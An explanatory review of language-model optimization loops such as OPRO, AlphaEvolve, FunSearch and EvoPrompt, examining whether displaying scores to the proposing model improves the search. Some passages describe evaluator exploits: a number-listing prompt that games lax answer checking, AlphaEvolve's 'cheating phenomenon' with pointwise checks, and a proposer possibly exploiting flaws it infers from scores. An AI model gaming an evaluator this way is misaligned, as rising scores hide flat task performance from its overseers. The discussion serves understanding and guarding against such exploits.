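# Showing numeric scores to language models that propose solutions in optimization loops

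## What happens when a language model is shown past attempts and their scores?

Many research systems use a large language model to search for better solutions, which may be computer programs, mathematical constructions, or prompts for language models. One request seldom yields a very good solution, so these systems ask many times, score each answer automatically, and include some of the earlier answers in the next request. Two examples come from Google DeepMind. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang et al., 2023) introduced OPRO, which was used mainly to improve prompts, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) presented a coding agent of the same name.

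The language model that writes new solutions is the *proposer*, and each solution it writes is a *candidate*. The *evaluator* gives every candidate a numeric *score*, which papers also call fitness, reward or objective value. The evaluator may be a program that runs the candidate, a set of test questions, or a second language model acting as judge. The score is always an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants, the *true objective*.

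### The loop

*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) breaks this kind of search into five steps, which most systems follow with small variations.

1. A controlling program samples a few past candidates from a database. At the start the database may hold a single crude candidate that the user supplied.
2. The controlling program builds the *meta-prompt*, the full text that goes to the proposer. It contains a description of the task, the sampled candidates and, in some systems, their scores.
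3. The proposer writes one or more new candidates.
4. The evaluator tests each new candidate and returns a score.
5. The controlling program stores the candidates with their scores, and the loop begins again until the budget runs out.

Systems differ widely in how many proposals they sample from the model. A default OPRO run has 200 rounds with eight new prompts in each. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, drew on the order of a million samples from its model for the results reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023).

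The proposer's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed during the search. It can learn from earlier rounds only through the meta-prompt, by in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to information in its prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, a model that reads a few English words paired with their French translations can then translate a new word.

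### Two routes from a score to the next candidate

A score can influence what the proposer writes next in two ways. In *selection*, the controlling program uses the scores to decide which candidates to keep and which to put into the meta-prompt. In *score display*, it prints the score beside the candidate, and the proposer reads it. A system can use either alone, and many use both.

For example, suppose the task is to find an instruction that helps a small language model with school arithmetic. The evaluator places the instruction before each of 400 problems and returns the percentage that the small model answers correctly. After the first round, the database holds four candidates with their scores: "Be careful." (62.50), "Write out each calculation first." (74.25), "Answer the question." (61.25), and "Think step by step." (71.75).

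With selection alone, the controlling program keeps the best two of the four candidates and copies their text into the next meta-prompt without their scores. The four candidates averaged 67.4, and the two it keeps average 73.0. Language models tend to continue patterns in a prompt, so the new candidates will probably resemble "Think step by step." and "Write out each calculation first." more than "Be careful."

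Now suppose the proposer's changes usually do harm, so that its four new candidates average 72, one point below their parents, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If their scores are normally distributed, the best of the four will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, at roughly 72 + 4.1 = 76.1, which is higher than any score in the database. The controlling program keeps that candidate, and the next round starts from better examples. The search therefore makes progress even though the proposer is never shown a score.

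The argument holds only if new candidates resemble the examples in the prompt, since otherwise choosing good examples would not affect what comes next. The candidates must also vary so that there are different ones to choose between. If the model copied its examples word for word, the search would stay stuck at 74.25.

In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) joined a few parent texts into a prompt and treated the language model's continuation as the offspring. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm outside the model chose the parents. The method worked on binary strings, equations, English sentences and Python code. The researchers attribute this to pattern completion, since a language model shown three texts of one kind tends to produce a fourth.

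A system can also pick past attempts at random, favouring high scores, instead of keeping only the top two. FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, then draws a group with overall score *s* with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where the temperature *T* controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. With *T* = 5 and each candidate in the example in its own group, this rule would pick "Write out each calculation first." about 56% of the time, "Think step by step." 34%, "Be careful." 5% and "Answer the question." 4%. Weak candidates are still picked occasionally, which helps when all the strong ones share the same limitation. As Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe it, the FunSearch prompt contains two sampled programs in order of score but not the scores themselves. Using this prompt, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional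 grid with no three on a line, larger than any such set known before, though only four of 140 runs reached that size.

The benefit of selecting past attempts by score depends on the problem. In tests on packing circles into a square, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that a rule favouring high-scoring parents did better than random search, which converged worst. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. One simple method asked the model for many independent programs, showed it no past attempts, and picked the best program. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random subset of earlier programs that had run without error, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.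 ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Still, some of the improvement that seems to come from guided search evidently comes from drawing many samples and keeping the best.

Unfiltered past attempts can also help. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) filled the prompt with a model's earlier attempts, both good and bad. The model did better than without them, and the improvement was almost the same when the researchers flipped the scores, randomised them or left them out.

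The effect of showing scores is hard to isolate. OPRO shows scores, but it also keeps only the best 20 prompts in the meta-prompt. Yang and colleagues observed that after one much better prompt appears, the proposer writes others like it, these push the worse ones out of the list, and a few rounds later the whole batch jumps in quality. Selection and imitation could produce that jump even if the scores were hidden. Improvement in a system that both selects prompts and shows their scores is therefore weak evidence that the scores helped. A proper test would select candidates the same way in every condition and vary only what the proposer is told about them.

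### Four ways to present the same candidates

The table shows what the proposer would read in the arithmetic example under four such conditions. Each condition includes the same four candidates, so selection does not affect the comparison.

| Place in the prompt | Candidates only | Sorted candidates | Coarse scores | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Be careful. | Answer the question. | Answer the question. (60) | Answer the question. (61.25) |
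| 2nd | Write out each calculation first. | Be careful. | Be careful. (60) | Be careful. (62.50) |
| 3rd | Answer the question. | Think step by step. | Think step by step. (70) | Think step by step. (71.75) |
| 4th | Think step by step. | Write out each calculation first. | Write out each calculation first. (70) | Write out each calculation first. (74.25) |

With candidates only, the list has no meaningful order. The proposer has to rely on whatever it absorbed in training about which instructions work.

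When the candidates are sorted, the meta-prompt adds a line stating that the list runs from worst to best. This gives the proposer the evaluator's ranking without any scores, so it cannot tell how far apart the candidates are. "Be careful." scores 1.25 points higher than "Answer the question.", and the next candidate scores 9.25 points higher still, but the list does not show that the second gap is larger.

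Coarse scoring keeps the sorted order but rounds each score down to a multiple of five, which divides the scale from 0 to 100 into 20 buckets. This restores the large gap in the middle of the list. The two weak candidates now share a score, as do the two strong ones, so only list position separates the candidates within each pair.

Exact scores also restore the small differences, and whether those are meaningful depends on the evaluator. On 400 problems, a score near 73% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of problems alone, so the 2.5 points between the two best candidates could easily be luck. A proposer that reads "74.25" can't tell from the digits how accurate the score is.

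### Two ways for a high score to mislead

Suppose many of the 400 problems happen to be about prices. A new candidate, "Give the answer in dollars and cents," scores 77 on them but 70 on 400 fresh problems with fewer prices. This is *sample overfitting*, where a gain is real on the evaluator's test cases but does not carry over to new ones.

Overfitting is common in practice. Yang and colleagues report that the prompts OPRO found often scored 5% to 20% higher on the training questions than on the test questions. Chance can produce a similar gap, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours candidates whose scores were lucky. Gideoni and colleagues saw this in automated searches for programs that arrange several calls to a language model to solve competition mathematics. The searches had chosen their winners on small, noisy evaluations. When the researchers evaluated the winners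 ten times, their accuracy on the questions used to select them was lower than first reported.

An *evaluator exploit*, by contrast, raises the score through a flaw in the marking rule. Suppose the evaluator counts an answer as correct whenever the right number appears anywhere in the small model's output. The candidate "List every whole number from 0 to 10,000, then answer." will score close to 100, provided the model follows the instruction and most answers are whole numbers in that range. It will score just as well on fresh problems, even though the small model has not become any better at arithmetic.

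Each remedy fixes only one of the problems. Testing on fresh problems would expose the dollars-and-cents candidate but not the number-listing one. A stricter rule that grades only the final line of the output would stop the number-listing trick, but the dollars-and-cents candidate would keep its inflated score of 77.

Real exploits can be harder to classify than these two examples. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. In one form, a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluator checked it only at separate points. A function can pass at all of those points and still be negative between them. Checking new points would catch some of these functions, as with overfitting, but the fault is in the checking method, and the lasting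 fix is a check that covers the gaps.

An optimization loop can exploit an evaluator even if the proposer doesn't understand how the evaluator works. If the instruction to list numbers turns up by accident, selection will keep it and show it again, and the proposer will write variations on it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) includes selection, along with changes to weights and prompts, among the ways optimization can exploit an evaluator's mistakes. Rising scores can then hide task performance that has stayed flat or got worse. If the proposer is shown scores, it might also exploit the evaluator deliberately, because seeing one odd candidate jump from the seventies to nearly 100 gives it a clue about how the marking works.

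The remaining questions are how displayed scores affect the search beyond the effects of selection and the examples, and what information the scores give the proposer about the evaluator, including its flaws.

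## Which systems show the scores, and in what form?

OPRO and AlphaEvolve include scores in the meta-prompt, while FunSearch shows the model only which of two programs did better. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a prompt optimizer, uses scores only for selection. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), another prompt optimizer, withholds the scores because its model did not seem to understand them.

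Google also sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. Its undated user guide, which includes Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, advises customers on what their evaluators should return. The table compares these prompt formats.

| System | Past candidates in the prompt | Scores printed? | Number format | Order | Other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | The 20 best instructions so far | Yes | Whole percentages | Worst to best, as the prompt states | Three sample questions with answers |
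| EvoPrompt, genetic algorithm | Two parents | No | None | As drawn | None |
| EvoPrompt, differential evolution | Four, including the current best | No | None | Fixed roles | None |
| Promptbreeder | None, one or a list, depending on the operation | No | None | Random, by score or by date | A correct worked solution, in one operation |
| FunSearch | Two programs | No | None | Worse first, with numbered names | None |
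| AlphaEvolve, sample in the white paper | Prior programs and the current one | Yes, several metrics | Three decimals | Current program last | Program output, optional |
| AlphaEvolve, cloud guide | Previous programs | Yes, with sub-scores | A range such as 0 to 100 advised | Not specified | Text from the evaluator |

### Whole percentages, decimals and target scores

OPRO's meta-prompt opens with a statement that the texts below are in ascending order of score and that higher scores mean better quality. Each instruction has its score underneath. In Yang and colleagues' example, "Let's figure it out!" has a score of 61 and "Let's solve the problem." has 63. Three questions from the training set, with their correct answers, follow the list, and a marker in each shows where the new instruction will go. The meta-prompt ends with a request for a new text that differs from the old ones and scores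 as high as possible. The controlling program sends the same meta-prompt eight times per round to get eight new instructions.

OPRO rounds scores to the nearest percent, and the detail lost depends on the number of questions used for scoring. For GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, Yang and colleagues scored instructions on 3.5% of 7,473 training problems, or about 261. One more correct answer raises the score by 0.38 points, so two or three neighbouring results round to the same number. For Big-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, they used 20% of at most 250 questions. With 50 questions, each correct answer adds exactly two points, so rounding loses nothing.

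The rounding affects only the display, and a controlling program can still rank candidates by their exact scores.

AlphaEvolve's sample prompt shows more scores and gives accuracy to three decimals, ten times finer than a whole percentage. Novikov and colleagues print a shortened version of the prompt, which comes from a task of improving an image classifier. A line above each program gives its accuracy, a second metric based on its prediction loss, and the average of the two. An earlier program has scores of 0.796, 0.230 and 0.513, and the current program, which the proposer has to modify, has 0.862, 0.387 and 0.624. The separate metrics show the proposer that the current program is better on both measures, whereas a higher average alone could also come from a large gain on one and a small loss on the other.

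Some AlphaEvolve runs may not have used this format, because users can tailor the prompt. Novikov and colleagues list "rendered evaluation results" among the options. These usually consist of a program, the output from running it, and its scores. Users can also add equations, code or research papers, and supply alternative wordings that the system picks from at random.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator can return several scores even when the designer cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results on that score. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to have different structures, and that including these varied examples in the prompt leads the model to write more varied programs. Under this explanation, the extra scores help by affecting which programs are chosen for the prompt, so they would help even if the prompt contained no numbers.

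Google Cloud's guide recommends that customers rescale scores to a range such as 0 to 100, because the model might not meaningfully distinguish a strong candidate's score of 0.0000001 from a weaker one's 0.00000001. The guide presents this as practical advice and cites no experiment. The size of the problem depends on how scores are displayed. In the three-decimal format of the white paper's sample, both scores would appear to the model as 0.000, even though one is ten times the other.

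The same guide recommends awarding partial credit. If candidate programs play a tournament and are scored only by the number of matches won, many will tie, and the controlling program will have no basis for choosing parents among them. Google Cloud suggests adding a small bonus for the share of possible points scored within matches, with a weight below one so that an extra win always counts for more. With a weight of 0.5, two programs that each win three matches would get 3.3 and 3.2 if they scored 60% and 40% of the points. The guide gives selection as its reason, but the proposer would also see the extra detail if the prompt displays it.

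In the cloud service, the evaluator should return one overall score, a breakdown into sub-scores and penalties, and a text describing what went wrong, according to Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*. A candidate that fails the first checks, for example because its code has a syntax error, might receive a penalty of minus one trillion. This penalty keeps the candidate from being a parent but doesn't identify the error. The text can describe the error, and Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* explains that the system automatically appends it to later prompts. According to the guide, feedback such as "evaluation failed" is too vague, and long logs are too wordy.

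The open-source systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both include scores in the prompt. OpenEvolve, a reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, shows the scores of the current program and earlier ones, and can add error messages from the evaluator. ShinkaEvolve shows a combined score and any other metrics the user marks as public. Metrics marked as private stay out of the prompt, so a user can record a measurement without showing it to the model.

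Some systems search over lists of numbers instead of text or code. In one OPRO test, the proposer had to find the slope *w* and intercept *b* of the line used to generate 50 noisy data points. The meta-prompt contained the 20 best pairs (*w*, *b*), sorted by objective value, along with those values. Yang and colleagues left out the formula for the objective, since a model that has it can often calculate the answer directly. They report that GPT-4 was the best of three models at proposing a sensible next step. When the objective value fell as the pair changed from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely to try (8, 4). A list of the three pairs from worst to best would have suggested the same step without the values.

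*Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024) introduced EvoLLM, which relies more on the scores than OPRO does. It converts each candidate's coordinates to whole numbers, sorts the candidates from worst to best, and asks for a new candidate at a stated target score. That target is meaningful only in relation to the earlier candidates' scores, whereas a model can respond to OPRO's request for a score "as high as possible" by imitating the last few entries and ignoring their scores.

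### Scores that the proposer never sees

EvoPrompt and OPRO both use a language model to rewrite prompts, and both keep the prompts that score well. According to Yang and colleagues, OPRO gives the proposer sample questions and the accuracies of past prompts, while EvoPrompt gives it neither. The pseudocode by Guo and colleagues is consistent with this, since in both versions of EvoPrompt the step that calls the language model takes only prompts as input, and the scores stay in the surrounding program.

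The first version is a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It draws two parent prompts from a population of ten. The proposer combines them into a new prompt and makes some random changes. Once there are ten new prompts, the controlling program scores them and keeps the best ten from the old and new prompts combined.

EvoPrompt draws parents in proportion to their scores, so a prompt's chance of being drawn is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. This favors better prompts only slightly when the scores are accuracies of similar size. For the four arithmetic instructions from the first section, the rule would pick the best one (74.25) about 27.5% of the time and the worst (61.25) about 22.7%. FunSearch's rule with a temperature of 5 gave 56% and 4% for the same two instructions.

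Most of the selection pressure towards better prompts in EvoPrompt must then come from discarding the worse half of the merged population. This is consistent with one of the paper's comparisons, in which Guo and colleagues chose parents at random instead of by the proportional rule and changed nothing else. The average score across a sentiment task and a text simplification task fell only from 48.17 to 47.50.

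The second version borrows from differential evolution, a method for optimizing lists of numbers. Its basic operation is **y** = **a** + *F*(**b** − **c**), which takes the difference between two candidates **b** and **c**, scales it by a factor *F*, and adds it to a third candidate **a**. EvoPrompt translates this into instructions for working with text:

1. The proposer finds the parts in which two randomly chosen prompts differ.
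2. It rewrites those parts.
3. It works the rewritten parts into the best prompt found so far, which the template calls Prompt 3.
4. It mixes the result with a fourth prompt, the one currently up for replacement.

The controlling program scores the new prompt and keeps it if it is better than the one it would replace. The idea behind the first step is that good prompts probably work partly because of what they have in common, so those parts should stay unchanged.

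Here the scores influence the proposer by determining which text goes into which slot. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing the best prompt in the third slot with a randomly chosen one. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, accuracy fell from 75.55% to 69.82%. On text simplification, the score fell slightly, from 46.21 to 45.89 on that task's own scale. The drop in accuracy is more than twice the standard deviation across the three runs, so it is probably real, though three runs are few.

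EvoPrompt improved on its starting point without showing the language model any scores. On 22 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, the genetic algorithm version beat the standard instruction "Let's think step by step." by 2.5% on average, and the differential evolution version beat it by 3.5%. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the same search would have done better if the model had seen the scores.

### Order and names in place of numbers

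Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that FunSearch reinforces the order of its two programs with version names. If the function is called "priority", the worse program becomes "priority_v0" and the better one "priority_v1". The prompt ends with the header of "priority_v2", which the model has to complete. Higher-numbered versions of code usually improve on earlier ones, and a model trained on code can continue that pattern.

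The version numbers rank programs only within a single prompt. A program may appear as v1 beside a weaker program and as v0 in a later prompt beside a stronger one. The prompt therefore doesn't show how either program compares with the best one in the database. It also never includes failed programs, because FunSearch discards those that crash, run too long or produce invalid output.

Promptbreeder has nine ways of producing a new prompt and picks one at random each time. Some give the proposer a single parent prompt, or only a description of the problem. The ones most relevant to this section show it a list of prompts.

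One of these lists contains the current population in random order. The controlling program first drops prompts that are too similar to others, to encourage variety. Fernando and colleagues left the scores out because, in preliminary experiments, the model "did not understand these fitness values" and copied prompts already on the list.

This is the clearest published reason for hiding scores, but the evidence is thin. Fernando and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary experiments. They also note that their experience contradicts findings by Mirchandani and colleagues from the same year, and they leave the question to future work. OPRO, also from Google DeepMind and published at about the same time, included scores in its prompts to models of the same PaLM 2 family. The difference in outcome may have come from the wording of the prompts, the kind of list, or something else in the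 set-up.

The scores in Promptbreeder are also noisy, because it evaluates each prompt on a random batch of 100 training questions, and two prompts may be scored on different questions. At a true accuracy of 80%, a score from 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so small differences between prompts are weak evidence that one is better. OPRO uses the same questions throughout a run, which makes its scores easier to compare.

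Other operations in Promptbreeder show prompts in order of quality. One lists the population from worst to best, although its heading describes the order as descending. Another lists past prompts that were each the best in the population at some point, from oldest to newest, under a heading that describes them as "in ascending order of quality". The hope was that a model could extend the progression from poor prompts to good ones. Promptbreeder therefore gives the proposer some score information through the order of the prompts, even though it never shows the numbers.

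### Which published comparisons isolate the display?

Novikov and colleagues report five ablations for AlphaEvolve, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. None of them removes only the scores, though two could be mistaken for doing so. "No context in the prompt" leaves out explicit background such as instructions, equations and literature, which the white paper lists separately from evaluation results. "No evolution" gives the model the same initial program every time, so it removes all later candidates along with their scores. The other three use only a small language model, restrict the search to one function instead of the whole file, or switch off "meta prompt evolution". A meta prompt in AlphaEvolve is a set of instructions that the model writes for itself, not the full prompt with past candidates.

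All five variants did worse than the complete system at finding faster ways to multiply matrices. On a second task, packing spheres around a central one, Novikov and colleagues tested only two of the variants, one without context and one without evolution, and both again did worse. These results suggest that past programs and background information help, but they don't show whether printing the scores does.

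FunSearch's ablations have a similar gap. Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed the fixed program skeleton around the evolving function, the reuse of past programs, the separate subpopulations that maintain diversity, and the second program in the prompt. The last ablation bears somewhat on ranking, because a single program has nothing to be ranked against. FunSearch found a complete solution to a hard combinatorial problem in two of five runs with two programs in the prompt, and in one of five with one. But removing the second program removed an example as well as the ranking, and a difference of one run is too small to interpret anyway.

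Yang and colleagues compared OPRO, which shows scores to the proposer, with EvoPrompt, which does not, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. The systems also differed in the number of past prompts shown, in the sampling temperature (1.0 for OPRO and 0.5 for EvoPrompt), and in whether the proposer saw any sample questions. On GSM8K, with GPT-3.5 as the proposer and two generic instructions as the starting point, OPRO improved steadily and both versions of EvoPrompt got worse. Yang and colleagues attribute EvoPrompt's decline to the missing sample questions, without which the model had little idea what task the prompts were for. When they started from instructions that named the task, on a set of questions about sports, the differential version of EvoPrompt found better prompts than the ones it began with, though its progress was less stable than OPRO's.

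An ablation within OPRO comes closest to isolating the effect of displaying scores. Yang and colleagues kept the instructions in ascending order of accuracy and showed the accuracies as whole percentages, in 20 buckets, or not at all. They concluded that the scores helped the proposer.

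## Does showing scores improve the search?

### Removing the accuracies from OPRO

In the OPRO ablation, PaLM 2-L proposed the instructions, and text-bison, another Google model, used them to answer the questions. Yang and colleagues ran the search on GSM8K and on sports_understanding, one of the Big-Bench Hard tasks, and repeated each run three times. The three versions of the meta-prompt differed only in whether they showed the accuracies as whole percentages, in 20 buckets, or not at all.

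The search did worse when the proposer wasn't shown the accuracies. Yang and colleagues think the numbers help the proposer tell how much the instructions differ in quality and write new ones more like the best. They infer this from the accuracy curves and don't report measuring how similar the new instructions were to the old.

With the accuracies hidden, the proposer still saw the instructions in order of quality, and the controlling program still dropped everything outside the top 20. The ablation therefore tests only what numbers add to a ranking. A proposer given an unsorted list might gain more from the numbers, or might not use them at all.

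Scores could plausibly give the model useful information, because the wording of an instruction is a poor guide to its accuracy. With PaLM 2-L answering the GSM8K test questions, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%. A blend of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", scored 49.4%. A sorted list without scores would put the blend last but would not show that it is about 22 points behind the best.

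Yang and colleagues plot the results as curves averaged over three runs, with standard deviation bands, but give no table. The curves suggest that showing accuracies helps, but not precisely by how much. They also don't establish how much of the advantage would carry over to test questions, and OPRO's training accuracies were often well above its test accuracies. Three runs per version is also very few. Even if all three runs with accuracies had finished above all three without, chance would produce that result one time in 20.

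The curves also compare whole searches rather than single proposals, so a visible gap at the end could come from a very small effect on each proposal. If showing the accuracies makes each new instruction slightly better, those instructions enter the next meta-prompt, and the advantage can grow over many rounds.

The effect of showing scores may also depend on the proposer. Elsewhere in the paper, "PaLM 2-L" means the version without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Yang and colleagues found that this version worked better when the meta-prompt looked like a series of examples to continue. If they also used it in the ablation, the result comes from a model that completes patterns, and a present-day assistant model might use the scores differently.

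### EvoLLM and RoboMorph

Lange and colleagues also tried removing the scores in EvoLLM, the system that asks for new coordinates at a stated target score. Each line of its prompt covers one generation of candidates and gives the best objective value so far, then the coordinates of the best candidate and a few others.

Lange and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the small model PaLM-XS on two standard functions, a smooth bowl called Sphere and a curved valley called Rosenbrock. Over five runs, GPT-4 did worse without the objective values. They mention no such drop for PaLM-XS and conclude that the effect can differ between models, although their figure caption describes a drop without limiting it to GPT-4. They give no numbers in the text for either model.

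This ablation also removes the past values and the request for a target value together, so GPT-4's worse result may come partly from losing the target.

*RoboMorph* (Qiu, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) searches for robot body designs. GPT-4o writes each design in a formal grammar, a simulation trains a controller for it, and the score is the robot's average forward speed. The next prompt contains the three best designs so far, each with GPT-4o's reasoning for it. A full run tests 1,600 designs and takes about 200 GPU hours.

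Qiu and colleagues compared four versions on flat ground, with eight runs of each: asking for designs with no optimization, prompting without evolution, evolution with scores in the prompt, and evolution without scores. The versions with evolution beat those without it. Including scores in the prompt brought "only minor benefit", and the researchers warn that it can reduce diversity because the model stays too close to the top designs. They call this near-copying overfitting, but it is different from the sample overfitting described earlier.

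They left the scores out of the finished system for this reason. That gives up a small measured gain in speed for a gain in variety, which they judged qualitatively and say they did not formally measure.

Less variety doesn't necessarily hurt the search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, and the average novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final result. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the search space. Novelty helped only while the search remained fairly concentrated. Showing scores could therefore help if it keeps the proposer near the best designs and the proposer refines them, but it could hurt if the proposer just repeats them. Qiu and colleagues saw repeated proposals of similar designs, but the small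 gain in fitness suggests that some proposals were also improvements.

### OPRO with smaller models

Showing scores to a model doesn't guarantee progress. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) tested OPRO on GSM8K with several models weaker than those in the original paper, and with Gemini-Pro for comparison. Each model served as both proposer and scorer. Each run lasted 100 rounds instead of the default 200, and the other settings matched the original paper's. The table compares the accuracy of OPRO's instruction with that of two simple baselines.

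| Model | "Let's think step by step" | The same phrase with two worked examples | OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | 24.26% | 24.87% | 29.81% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.52% | 38.13% | 32.13% |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 32.75% | 37.15% | 31.24% |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 39.35% | 48.67% | 27.98% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.29% | 69.67% | 76.92% |

OPRO beat both baselines with Gemini-Pro and LLaMA-2-7b, and lost to both with the other three models. The researchers conclude that small models lack the ability to optimize. But the results don't follow size neatly, since the smallest LLaMA model gained and the largest did worst relative to the baselines. For both, OPRO found the instruction "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection to school arithmetic.

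In some failures, the model did not attempt the task, so it could not benefit from the scores. When the researchers gave LLaMA-2-13b OPRO's line-fitting problem, it produced a request for help that described an unsuccessful attempt at gradient descent.

The wording of the meta-prompt also had a large effect. With LLaMA-2-13b as the proposer, four versions of the surrounding instructions led to final accuracies between 10.39% and 31.24%. A single ablation of the score display uses only one wording, so its result might change with another.

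Every run displayed scores, so the experiment tests the OPRO loop as a whole, and the same models might have done better or worse without the numbers. It does show that a result from one model may not hold for another. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* provides broader evidence. Models that solved the tasks about equally well without any search often performed very differently after 30 generations. All the models had the same prompts and selection rules, so the difference came from how each one used the same kind of information.

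### Tests with newer models

Kwon and colleagues removed the scores more completely than OPRO's ablation did, and found that attempts helped about as much without scores as with them. Their main test used Qwen-3.5-9B on three sets of 40 tasks. Two sets were Python programming problems, scored by the share of unit tests passed. The third came from ScienceWorld, a text game where the player does school science experiments. The model made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, and the researchers repeated everything with three random seeds.

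The prompt held up to ten earlier attempts. When there were more than ten, the controlling program chose ten at random, regardless of score. Without the printed scores, the model therefore had no ranking or filter to show which attempts were good. Even so, the curves with and without scores stayed close together on all three sets.

This result is surprising because OPRO's proposer did worse without the numbers, even though it still had the ranking. The difference is possibly because a capable model can often judge a program by reading it. It may notice a missing case without being told that the program passed 60% of its tests. But it can't tell by reading two friendly phrases that one raises a different model's accuracy in arithmetic and the other lowers it. Selection may also contribute, because OPRO carries forward only the better instructions, which can amplify a small advantage, while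 Kwon and colleagues kept bad attempts alongside good ones.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Their prompt contains as many earlier attempts as fit, good and bad, with the scores labelled "Reward". In one version, the instructions alternate between asking for an answer unlike any earlier attempt and asking for the best answer in light of the highest-scoring ones. In the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four given numbers, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 puzzles within 50 attempts, compared with 49% for choosing the best of many independent attempts.

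To see what the scores contributed, Song and colleagues tested one variant that printed zero for every attempt and another that left the scores out and always asked for a different answer. Both variants performed worse than the original method on the Game of 24, a creative writing task and ScienceWorld. They report these results as curves.

Neither variant isolates the effect of removing the scores. One replaces them with zeros, which falsely suggests that every attempt failed equally and makes a request to build on the highest-scoring attempts meaningless. The other omits the scores but also changes the instruction, so that the model must always give a different answer. This steers it away from refining its best attempt, whether or not the prompt identifies that attempt.

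The Game of 24 prompt also gave more than one score per attempt. In a separate call, GPT-4.1 rated each of the four reasoning steps from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to make 24. A low rating after a high one shows which step was the mistake. These ratings are much more useful than a single score for the whole attempt, and they may account for part of the benefit in this game.

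The instructions alone probably don't explain why the two groups disagree. Kwon and colleagues also tried prompts that told the model to explore, exploit good attempts or reason about the scores, and removing the scores still made little difference. The choice of model may matter, since GPT-4.1 and a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model could differ in how well they use numbers across a long prompt. The two flawed variants could also account for much of the drop.

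Richer feedback had a much larger effect in *PINNForge* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Their system uses Qwen3.8-27B to design neural networks that solve differential equations. The three best designs so far serve as parents. For each parent, the prompt shows how far it was from satisfying the equation and the boundary conditions during training, whether its training stalled, and whether it was numerically stable. The prompt also includes a summary of earlier successes and failures in the same run.

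When Yu and colleagues removed both the scores and the diagnostics from PINNForge's search, the error rose to a median of 12.10 times that of the full system across 25 equations. Removing the evolutionary search instead raised it to 10.10 times. Good parents were thus of little use when the model did not know how they had behaved, whereas RoboMorph did nearly as well without scores. The missing diagnostics seem the likelier cause of PINNForge's higher error, because a report that training stalled suggests what to change, which a high error alone does not.

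### What selection and iteration add over plain prompting

Some comparisons measure the value of the whole loop rather than the value of feedback alone. Yang and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L for 50 instructions in a single step, showing it only the starting instruction, its accuracy and some sample questions. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test questions. By the fifth step, the normal loop had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. Both versions showed accuracies, so the gain came from feeding better instructions back into the prompt, plus any effect of their scores.

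Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) made a similar comparison with more runs in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python programs that divide a mobile network cell's radio capacity among several services as reception changes. One method generated 64 independent programs and kept the best. The other generated 16, then made four revisions in each of 12 rounds, also for a total of 64. The researchers ran each method ten times and tested the winning programs on 200 simulated reception patterns that were not used in the search.

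The evolved programs scored 0.327 on average, against 0.158 for independent prompting. These are 32.1% and 16.3% on a scale where a simple program with fixed thresholds gets 0% and a controller with perfect knowledge of current reception gets 100%. Results varied a lot from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.192 and 0.160, but the difference between the averages is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

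Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari describe the experiment as measuring the contributions of fitness feedback and starting programs. In the evolutionary search, the controlling program uses fitness to choose the best four programs as possible parents, and the prompt shows the chosen parent's fitness. The prompt also includes the parent's code and diagnostics, such as how often each service met its target speed. Independent prompting has none of these, so the doubled score can't be credited to the printed number.

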